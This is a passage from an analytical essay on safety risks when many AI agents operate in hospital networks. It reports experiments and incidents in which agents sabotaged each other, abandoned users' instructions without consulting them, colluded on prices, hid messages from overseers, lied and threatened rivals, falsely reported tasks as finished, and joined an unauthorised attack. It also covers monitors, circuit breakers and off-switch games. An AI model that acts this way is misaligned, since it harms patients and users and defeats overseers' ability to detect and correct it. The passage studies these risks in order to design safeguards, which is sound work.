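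Something like this happened in Anthropic's experiment with job requests, where in one run the system accepted only about one job per 20,500 requests. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they flooded the system with programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness to cooperate. A hospital could allow one open request per patient and rank requests by urgency. Agents with different goals might still exaggerate how urgent their patients are, so someone would have to check a sample of requests.

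Antibiotic resistance is a slower version of the same problem. An agent that always recommends the strongest antibiotic may help its own patient slightly, but if every agent does this, bacteria become resistant and the drug stops working for everyone. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Newer models may do better, but the test shows that agents don't reliably protect a shared resource even when they will all need it later.

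### A hospital's agent and an insurer's

Hammond and colleagues call a disagreement a conflict only when another outcome would leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If an insurer refuses to pay for a useless scan, the hospital loses what the insurer gains, so this may well not be a conflict in their sense. A dispute does qualify if both sides waste time on it and end up with the decision they would have reached anyway.

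The agents that OpenAI is testing with Cigna and other partners already copy patients' information into insurers' forms. Suppose an insurer uses its own agent to examine those forms. With one form per request, the insurer decides within a day and approves 800 of every 1,000 scans. Its agent then asks for more documents, because some hospitals give up, which saves the insurer money. The hospitals' agents answer every question, however pointless. After four extra rounds of two days each, the insurer approves the same 800 scans, but the patients have waited nine days instead of one.

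Staff have always done this, but they get tired, and each extra letter takes an employee's time, which limits how many either side sends. An agent can send thousands at almost no cost. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. A patient's assistant could do the same with specialists. If every patient held five appointments and used one, four-fifths of the bookings would be for people who weren't coming.

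Making the two agents more faithful to their owners doesn't help here, because the hospital's and the insurer's interests differ and each agent is already doing what its owner asked. But agents could make an agreement easier to reach and enforce. The two sides might agree on a list of findings that always justify a scan, let their agents approve those cases immediately, and have people review only the rest.

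### Agents with incompatible instructions

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. They worked on the same machine, and at first none knew about the others. Each had a legitimate instruction from a user, but at most one could succeed.

All the models that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and sorted the endings into four kinds:

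- force, in which one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, in which all but one refused to go on;
- truce, in which all of them agreed on a solution;
- no settlement within the four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, one agent had already won by force and then reversed its actions. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the others out before looking for a better solution, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. If one agent in a hospital shut another out of patients' records for an hour, it could do harm even if the agents apologised afterwards, as some did in the experiment.

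A truce doesn't necessarily give people what they asked for, either. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. One agent looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions without consulting the users. In other runs, the agents stopped and asked a person to decide, which seems better.

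A similar clash could easily arise in a hospital. The pharmacy might have an agent that switches patients to the cheapest equivalent drug, while the ward for elderly patients has one that keeps their medicines unchanged to avoid confusion. Each agent would treat the other's changes to the drug list as errors and correct them, so a patient's tablets might change several times a day. Hospital agents would probably have less power to sabotage each other than those in Anthropic's experiment, since a hospital needn't give them control over other agents' accounts. But Anthropic says it based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

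### Fixing prices

Competition among sellers normally keeps prices down because any seller can gain customers by charging less. Suppose five suppliers pay $10 for a pack of the replacement blood pressure drug and charge $15. Together they sell 1,000 packs a week, so each sells 200 and makes $1,000. If one cuts its price to $14 and the others take a week to notice, it sells all 1,000 packs and makes $4,000. The others then have to cut their prices too, and the price eventually falls close to $10.

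If the others' agents notice the cut within a second and match the $14 before any hospital has ordered, the first supplier still sells 200 packs and makes only $800. It would have made more by leaving the price at $15. So when every supplier can react instantly, none has much reason to cut its price, even if they have never discussed it. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which the sellers make an agreement.

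Anthropic found that AI agents colluded on prices both with and without direct communication. It gave between three and eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by looking at a public board of listings.

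Some evidence of collusion comes from a real market, though not a medical one. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% where there were two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests collusion. The algorithms were much simpler than today's language models, and nobody needed to tell them to collude, since they could learn from experience that it was profitable.

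Banning private messages between suppliers' agents would therefore not be enough, although it would make explicit agreements harder. Hospitals could ask for sealed bids, so that suppliers can't match a price before the hospital has chosen. Allowing only larger price steps, such as whole dollars, could also help. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Cartea and colleagues which found that larger steps can obstruct collusion. A diagnostic network should also keep prices and purchasing plans out of the case reports it shares. If suppliers' agents could see that 300 hospitals had just received a warning about the old drug, they could time a price increase for the new one.

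### Whether AI systems keep one another in check

Collusion doesn't have to involve money. If a hospital uses one agent to draft diagnoses and another to check them, and rewards both for the number of reports they finish, the checker can raise both scores by approving everything. Many proposals for making AI safe use one AI system to supervise another, so they depend on the two not colluding.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, argues that collusion is fragile among AI systems that differ in design and role, because they are unlikely to all go along with the same scheme. For example, a pharmacy's system whose only task is to find wrong doses gains nothing from hiding a mistake by the system that prescribed the drug.

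This protection could be strong even if each system is unreliable. Suppose ten systems could each notice that somebody has falsified a patient's record, and each has only a 20% chance of reporting it. The hospital needs only one report to learn of the falsification. If the systems behave independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the hospital would find out about nine times out of ten.

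The calculation fails if the ten systems are copies of one model and all make the same choice, because the chance of silence is then 80%, the same as with one system. Copies often make the same choice, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that even different companies' models share many mistakes. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), therefore recommends that a system that monitors agents run on a different model from theirs, ideally one from a different family.

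Similar systems might cooperate even without exchanging messages. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. That would be welcome when two agents share a scanner, but not when one is supposed to report the other. Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. In a repeated game where each could gain by betraying the others, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time, which made all of them worse off.

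Reading the agents' messages is a useful but incomplete check. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message in ordinary text and another had to find it while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The rate rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Limiting reports to fixed fields, such as age, drug and platelet count, would make it harder to hide messages than in free text, but it would also make it harder to include an unexpected detail that could solve a case.

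Checking each agent separately can also miss harm that their actions cause together. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had divided a spying campaign among many copies of its model Claude, giving each a task that looked harmless. The same can happen in a hospital without bad intent. One agent may raise the dose of a drug within the allowed range while another adds a second drug that slows the first drug's breakdown. Each order would pass a check on its own, but together they could poison the patient.

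### What the attack on Hugging Face shows

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a security test in which they should have worked separately, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*.

This is strong evidence against relying on the number of agents alone for safety. Some of the agents refused to take part, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*. But Anderson, writing in late August, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. In the falsified-record example, the equivalent would be systems that decline to alter the record but tell nobody that others have. A hospital that wants its agents to check one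 another has to give them a way to raise an alarm and test whether they use it.

Some agents also treated others' participation in the attack as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that this influence may be weaker than it looks, because agents were unlikely to find the others' messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The share that joined, about 58%, is a poor guide to how many hospital agents would join in something harmful. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. The agents had also been assigned to break into systems, whereas diagnostic agents would be assigned to diagnose patients. A sanctioned medical network would have open channels that people can read, so its agents wouldn't need to find hidden ones. The incident does show that hospitals can't assume agents are independent just because nobody has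 connected them. It doesn't show that hospitals should keep their agents from communicating, because the abilities the attack required, such as dividing up work and leaving notes for others, would also make agents useful for retrieving patients' records or coordinating admissions.

All 1,200 agents also belonged to one company. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that agents owned by different people and organisations raise other questions. In a medical network, different owners would make the agents more varied, as Drexler's argument requires. But no single company could shut them all down, whereas OpenAI could in principle shut down all of its own.

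### Training agents to cooperate

Drexler's argument gets weaker if developers train their models to work together, which they have good commercial reasons to do. Anthropic's research tool, in which several copies of a model work in parallel, did 90% better than a single copy on the company's own test, although it processed nearly four times as much text. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives these figures and predicts that companies will train groups of agents to cooperate instead of writing rules for them by hand.

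Training models to take assignments from other agents may already have had side effects. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training is partly why its agents deferred to one another in July. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across tests without permission, though Anderson considers this case less serious. He doesn't know whether Anthropic uses the same kind of training, so the cause could be something more general.

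Training agents to distrust each other has risks too. Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to do well in business. In a simulated market called Vending Bench Arena, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened its rivals and refused to pay refunds. These behaviours disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Agents that stick firmly to their own task may be harder for a group to lead astray, but they may also fight harder over a shared drug list.

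Developers also cannot solve this simply by having another AI system penalise bad behaviour during training. Anderson argues that as long as the behaviour earns a high reward, training will push models to do it less visibly or to cooperate in hiding it.

Hospitals can't see most of this training, but they can ask suppliers whether their models have learned to follow other agents' instructions, and then test the models. For example, a hospital could have a simulated agent send its pharmacy system a wrong dose with a message that every other system has approved it.

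### When a group is harder to correct than its members

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives one reason a rational system might choose to be corrigible. A system that isn't sure whether its plan is good can gain by waiting for a person's decision, because the person may know better.

Suppose an agent thinks that stopping a patient's drug has a 60% chance of helping her, valued at +10, and a 40% chance of harming her, valued at −10. If the agent acts immediately, the expected value is 6 − 4 = +2. If it waits for a doctor who always judges correctly, the doctor will approve the change only when it helps, so the expected value is +6 and the agent should wait.

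The argument is weaker if the doctor makes mistakes or the agent is very confident. If the doctor judges correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = +4, which is still better than acting. But if the agent is 95% sure that the change will help, then with the same doctor, acting is worth +9 and waiting only +7.5, so the agent has a reason to bypass the doctor.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that a group may fail to wait even when each member would wait if it were alone. In their example, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to the undersea cables that carry internet traffic. Each can act immediately, wait for approval or switch itself off. The numbers show how good the result is for the first system:

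| First system | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Is off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second system is off, the first does better by waiting (5) than by acting (4), so it is corrigible on its own. If the second system waits, the first should wait too, and both get 6. But if the second system acts, the first gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Two systems that expect each other to act will therefore both act, and each will get 3 instead of 6.

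The two hospitals that need the replacement drug could be in this position. Each hospital's agent would normally wait for a pharmacist before placing a large order. But if it expects the other agent to order immediately, it has a reason not to wait, because the drug could be gone by the time the pharmacist answers. Both agents then order without waiting, and nobody has considered which hospital's patients need the drug more.

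How worrying this is depends on what the systems expect. With the numbers in the table, and assuming that the second system either acts or waits, the first does better by acting only if it thinks the second is more than two-thirds likely to act. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if both acting is a stable outcome, even when both waiting is stable too. This standard is strict, since a group that fails it might still wait nearly every time. The result is mathematical, and they didn't test any AI systems. They also find that some kinds of beliefs about the consequences keep a group corrigible.

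Still, the result means that a supplier who tests each agent alone hasn't shown that a network of them will accept correction. Faster agents may make the problem worse, because a rival agent can order during the ten minutes a pharmacist takes to answer.

### The environment that agents share

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that building well-behaved AI one model at a time isn't enough, and that once agents collaborate, their safety will depend on the world they share. MIT Media Lab's *intelligence is in the interaction* makes the related claim that changing the rules through which agents exchange signals can change how a group behaves, even if the agents stay the same.

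Several of the problems above look easier to solve by changing the environment the agents work in than by changing the agents. If the booking software accepts one request per patient, an agent gains nothing by sending thousands. If only one agent at a time can change a patient's drug list, and a doctor has to review any change that reverses a recent one, the pharmacy's agent and the ward's agent can't keep undoing each other's work. If the wholesaler releases the last stocks of a drug only after a pharmacist has compared both hospitals' needs, neither agent can get ahead by refusing to wait. These rules work even if the hospitals know nothing about how the agents were trained.

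But an obvious change to the environment can fail. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, removing the private channel left the agents with a public one that served the same purpose. Rules can also create new problems, since a drug list that only one agent can change at a time might delay an urgent correction. Before relying on its rules, a hospital would need to test them with the actual agents, including some with conflicting instructions.

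Rules are hardest to set when agents work across organisations. Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. For example, a hospital can limit how many documents its agent sends, and an insurer can limit how many its agent requests, but neither can set the other's limit. A patient who has waited nine days for approval of her scan would need to reach someone with authority over both organisations.

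## Human control of a network that works faster than people

Authority over every agent in a network does little good if the person who holds it learns of a mistake only after it has harmed patients. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when the most impressive learning machines played checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

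### Wiener's argument

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines can act faster than people can work out what the machines are doing, even if people would understand it eventually.
2. To stop a machine in time, people need to know that something is going wrong, as well as having a switch.
3. If the machine's actions are both fast and irreversible, the harm is complete before people know about it.
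4. So people can't rely on stopping such a machine. They need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

None of this requires a machine to be more intelligent than people. To illustrate step 2, Wiener described patients whose muscles work but who can't stand up because their nerves don't signal their body's position. Similarly, a hospital could have an off switch for every agent but not know when to use one.

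Step 3 holds only when an action is both fast and irreversible, and many medical decisions are fast but reversible. If agents wrongly cancel a blood pressure drug for 100,000 patients at ten in the morning, most of them will already have taken that day's tablet. Doctors who find the mistake by evening can reverse it before those patients miss a dose. If agents instead wrongly raise the rate of 100 infusion pumps, patients could be in danger within minutes. Wiener's argument is therefore much stronger for the pumps, although far fewer patients are involved.

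### Setting limits in advance

People may not need to judge each action if they set limits beforehand. For example, a doctor chooses a pacemaker's lowest and highest rates, and the device works within them for years without anyone approving each beat.

Setting limits in advance works for pacemakers because doctors know which heart rates are safe and the device can measure them. Nobody knows the safe range for many of the things a network does. Limits on single actions also don't prevent harm from combinations, such as two permitted drug changes that together poison a patient. People also have to choose the right limits, so Wiener's conclusion applies to the limits as much as to the machine's purpose. Setting them in advance means people make their judgments earlier, when they have more time but know less about the case.

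Limits on speed are more promising because they reduce the number of wrong actions agents can take before people respond, even when nobody foresaw the mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has an agent that can change 60 drug orders an hour, and staff need three hours to notice a mistake and stop it. The agents could make 180,000 wrong changes in that time. If each agent could make only two changes an hour without a doctor's approval, the maximum would be 6,000.

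A delay can work even better. If the pharmacy waits six hours before acting on agents' changes, staff who notice a problem within three hours can cancel every change before it takes effect. But correct changes would also be six hours late, which could be fatal for a patient having a severe reaction. The network could show its warning to the doctor immediately and delay only the changes that no doctor has approved.

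### Checking every result

Hospitals could instead have people check every result. If 1,000 hospitals each produce 500 results a day and each check takes two minutes, this would require about 2,080 people working eight hours a day.

That is only about two full-time reviewers per hospital, which many hospitals could afford. But two minutes is enough only for simple results. At 43 minutes each, the average that Solve-RD's experts spent on a family's DNA, the reviews would take almost 45,000 working days. Sharing would add much more work if every hospital checked all 500,000 of the network's results before using them. Even at two minutes per result, each hospital would need about 2,080 reviewers.

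Checking a random sample takes much less work. The rule of thumb for rare drug reactions, 3 divided by the risk, gives the sample size needed. If a fault affects 1 result in 1,000, a daily sample of 3,000 results, or three per hospital, has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty result. Checking the sample takes 100 hours of work a day, or about 12 or 13 people for the whole network.

However, the sample can only reveal that a fault exists. About 500 patients a day would receive faulty results, and the reviewers would see about three of those results. Sampling also often misses local problems. If one hospital's scanner spoils a tenth of that hospital's results, only 1 in 10,000 results across the network is affected, and the sample has a 26% chance of including one.

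A reviewer who finds an error may not recognise it as a sign of a new fault. If the software is already wrong about 2% of results, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 errors. A fault that adds one error per 1,000 results would raise that to 63, and the count normally varies by more than that from day to day. Detecting the fault reliably from the number of errors alone would take more than 200,000 checks, though reviewers might notice it sooner if the new errors had something in common, such as the same scanner. Hospitals should probably check all the results that could lead to drastic treatment and sample the rest.

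### Reviewers who defer to the software

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every wrong result they review. If they miss half, the sample has to be twice as large. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, could make them miss many more.

A review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would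 presumably not stay in use for long. But a better product might earn more trust, which would make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

Showing the evidence behind an AI system's suggestion doesn't always prevent false reliance on it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with CORA, an AI system that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

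The physicians also judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer. When the physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and because the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, a network that attaches the source of every report could make its wrong reports more persuasive too.

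All the physicians in this study recorded their own answers before seeing CORA's, so collecting independent opinions first doesn't stop doctors from abandoning correct ones later. But it does leave a record of the disagreement, and a hospital could send those cases to a third person who has seen neither answer.

Training may not be enough either. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations also made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

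Other trials are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, which probably made it easier to disagree with the software. But at that rate, the network's 500,000 daily results would still include about 1,140 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

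*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments. The notes of physicians with its help were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

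A human check can even make the result worse. On the 192 questions for which three physicians had rated its citations, CORA alone was right 168 times (87.5%), while physicians using it were right 82.6% of the time, although on a somewhat different set of questions. *AI Consilium* also cites several trials in which doctors with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone. Hospitals may still want a doctor to decide, because a doctor can examine the patient and take responsibility, but they can't assume that a doctor's involvement makes the diagnosis more accurate.

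### Supervising live or approving later

The safest way to supervise a medical chatbot is to have a doctor watch every conversation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), doctors did this while Google's system AMIE questioned 100 patients of a Boston clinic before their appointments. The doctors were to interrupt if a patient was in danger or severely distressed, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases.

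There were no interruptions in 100 conversations, but the true interruption rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same rule of thumb. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, which could well require more interruptions. The doctors also corrected errors when they talked with each patient after the chat, so interruption was not the patients' only protection. Each chat occupied a doctor from start to finish, so this kind of supervision saves the supervisors no time.

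In Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, the doctor approves the work later. Their version of AMIE, called g-AMIE, works like this:

1. It questions the patient by text, but doesn't give a diagnosis or recommend treatment.
2. A second agent checks each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary.
3. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
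4. A doctor reads everything when convenient, edits it, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

The researchers tested this on 60 invented cases played by actors. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of them, compared with 53.3% for primary care doctors working under the same restrictions. Vedadi and colleagues warn that doctors aren't used to working this way, so the comparison probably underestimates them.

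Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. A doctor could therefore handle about 1.7 times as many patients, which is useful but far from machine speed. Making g-AMIE faster won't raise that figure unless the doctor also spends less time on each review.

The doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Some edits may have served other purposes, such as making records clearer for billing, and the doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. But independent doctors rated the final decision as appropriate in only half the cases, and the supervising doctors found the work demanding. Approval makes a doctor responsible for the decision, but this study provides little evidence that approval improves the diagnosis.

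There are options in between. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a French telehealth company's chatbot, whose replies a doctor has to rate within 15 minutes. This limits how long a mistake can go unnoticed, but doctors have to be available whenever patients are.

### Circuit breakers and the flash crash

If people are too slow to stop a fault, they can have software stop it. A circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that automatically halts or slows a system when a measurement passes a limit. Stock exchanges have the most experience with such rules. Much of that experience comes from 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close.

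That September, the two American market regulators jointly reported that a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the stock market. The company had limited the program's sales in advance to 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, but the limit took no account of the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them to one another, which raised the number of trades, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast programs exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings.

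Then a circuit breaker at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and futures prices began to recover. Many individual shares had no such protection and kept falling, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The regulators responded with new circuit breakers:

- From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes.
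- From 2013, exchanges replaced this with bands around each share's recent price. They reject trades outside the band, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds.
- Also from 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the day.

The circuit breaker for the whole market stopped trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic began. On 24 August 2015, the circuit breakers for individual shares paused trading almost 1,300 times, which made it hard for traders to price funds that held the paused shares. So a circuit breaker that works well alone can cause new problems when hundreds act at once.

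A diagnostic network could use a similar rule. For example, if agents normally cancel 200 prescriptions an hour across the network, a circuit breaker could stop all automatic cancellations when the number reaches 1,000 in an hour. If a false report set off cancellations at the maximum rate of 60,000 an hour, the circuit breaker would act after one minute. About 1,000 patients would be affected, compared with 180,000 if cancellations continued for three hours until staff stopped them.

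A circuit breaker triggered by bursts of activity wouldn't catch a model that starts to miss one case in twenty, because missed diagnoses don't produce a burst. The network would also have to watch for unexpected falls in diagnoses, and a fall of one-twentieth for a rare disease could take months to detect. A real outbreak or a dangerous drug would also produce a burst, so the circuit breaker would interrupt the network when hospitals needed it most. The breaker should therefore stop agents from changing treatment but let them keep sending warnings that doctors can act on.

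Somebody also has to decide when to restart the network. Stock trading resumes after a fixed time because the pause is meant to give traders time to think, but a faulty diagnostic model will still be faulty after five minutes. Operators would do better to name the people who can restart the network and the evidence they need, and to have at least one of those people on duty at night.

### When patients can't wait

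Patients often can't wait out a pause the way investors can. When a market halts, investors keep their shares, and exchanges can cancel bad trades afterwards. But a patient with a blood infection gets worse while the system is off, and nobody can cancel a wrong dose once she has taken it.

Stopping an AI system may also leave a device it controls in a dangerous state. If software adjusts a patient's insulin every few minutes and someone switches it off, the pump might continue at the last rate or stop, or a nurse might take over. The hospital has to choose beforehand, and the right choice may differ between patients.

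Whether a hospital should stop a faulty system depends on what it has instead. Suppose the system normally misses 10% of diagnoses, and doctors working without it miss 20%. If a fault makes the system miss 15%, patients are still better off if doctors keep using it. But if the hospital has a backup that misses 12%, it should switch immediately. A good backup reduces harm during outages and lets hospitals stop a faulty system sooner.

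The fallback also has to handle the number of patients. With the software, the radiologist at Northwestern Medicine went from at least 75 seconds per X-ray report to about 45. A department with just enough staff to review 1,000 reports a day at the new speed could produce only 600 without the software, so its backlog would grow by 400 patients a day. A hospital that uses all the time saved to cut staff or take more patients has no fallback for a long outage, even if its radiologists are as skilled as ever.

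A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that doctors can lose some of their skill within months of starting to use AI. It followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

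Hospitals can test for both problems. Each department could work without the software for one shift a month, with extra staff on hand, and measure how many patients it treats and how many diagnoses it misses. This would keep staff in practice and show whether they can still find patients' drug lists when the network is down. Patients on those shifts may get slightly worse care, so a department could start with its least urgent cases.

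### One organisation or many

So far, someone has always been able to slow the agents down or switch them off. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, shows that whether this is possible depends on who governs the agents. It distinguishes three arrangements: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a system under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. This table applies the three arrangements to hospitals.

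| | One hospital group | Many hospitals with shared rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an agent | The group | Its owner, and others if the rules allow it | Its owner, if it has one who responds |
| Who can read the logs | The group | Each hospital reads its own, unless the rules require sharing | Often nobody can read all of them |
| What happens if an agent breaks a rule | The group changes or removes it | The members apply the agreed penalty | Others can refuse to deal with it |

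Even a single hospital group that has tested each of its agents can't assume they are safe together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by most of the same researchers, makes this point and covers only agents under one organisation's control. But the group can at least test its agents together, change any of them and shut them all down.

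When many hospitals share a network under common rules, each gives up some of this control. If an agent at a hospital 300 kilometres away sends false warnings, the man's hospital can ignore them but can't repair the agent or stop other hospitals from believing it.

Reid and colleagues agree with Wiener about speed. They expect failures to spread faster than people can intervene, and recommend relying more on automatic limits and other controls that still work when there are many agents. They distinguish controls that prevent failures, controls that limit the damage, and controls that check whether the others work. All of these depend on infrastructure such as agents' identities and logs, so a hospital network would have to build that first.

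This is mostly preparation for the future. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents by mid-2026 but rarely connected them deliberately, so hospitals still have time to agree on rules before their agents depend on one another.

### Identity, logs and the power to disconnect

To stop a faulty agent, people first have to know which one it is. "Hospital B's agent" isn't specific enough if hospital B runs 40 instances of three models. Each message could carry a signed label that identifies the instance, the model's version, the hospital responsible for it and what it is allowed to do. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's identity can be short-lived, and that threats of dismissal or legal liability don't work on it. Banning an agent achieves nothing if its owner can register the same software under a new name, so the identity has to be traceable to an organisation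 that can be penalised.

So that people can reconstruct what happened, a log should record, for each decision, the information the agent received, the version of the model, the agent's actions and the person who approved them. Separate software should write the log, since agents sometimes report that they have finished tasks when they haven't. The order of events can also be hard to establish. If two hospitals' clocks differ by two seconds and their agents answer each other in a tenth of a second, the combined log may show an answer before its question. Hospitals can easily fix this by including in each reply the number of the message it answers, but all of them have to do it.

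A hospital could also alter its log after an accident to hide its mistake. To prevent this, each hospital could send a short digital fingerprint of its log to an independent body every hour. The fingerprint reveals nothing about patients, but the log would no longer match it if anyone changed the log afterwards.

The power to disconnect a member is harder to design, because making it either too hard or too easy to use does harm. If disconnection needs a vote of 1,000 hospitals, a faulty agent could do harm for days. But if any hospital can disconnect any other, some will cut off hospitals that have done nothing wrong, by mistake or out of rivalry. If each of the 1,000 hospitals did this just once a year, there would be nearly three wrongful disconnections a day.

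One compromise is to let the network operator immediately block a hospital's outgoing reports for 24 hours. The hospital would still receive everyone else's warnings, so its patients would lose little. A longer block would need the agreement of a small committee, and the hospital could appeal. The operator would also have to trace and correct the reports the hospital had already sent, because false claims can persist after their source is blocked.

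### Who pays for an error

Reid and colleagues say that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. But working out who caused a harm can be difficult when several agents contributed to it, and some failures have no single origin.

Suppose a laboratory reports a patient's platelet count as lower than it really is. Hospital A's system passes the result on without checking it. Hospital B's system gives it too much weight and recommends stopping her heart drug, and her doctor approves this after 45 seconds. She then has a stroke, which she might have avoided if the laboratory, either hospital or the doctor had done better.

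Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's mistake. That test works here because the harm required each mistake, but it fails when either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the harm. If two systems independently send the same false warning and either would have persuaded the doctor, each supplier can argue that its warning made no difference. Many legal systems have other tests for such cases, but the patient still needs logs from both suppliers to show what happened.

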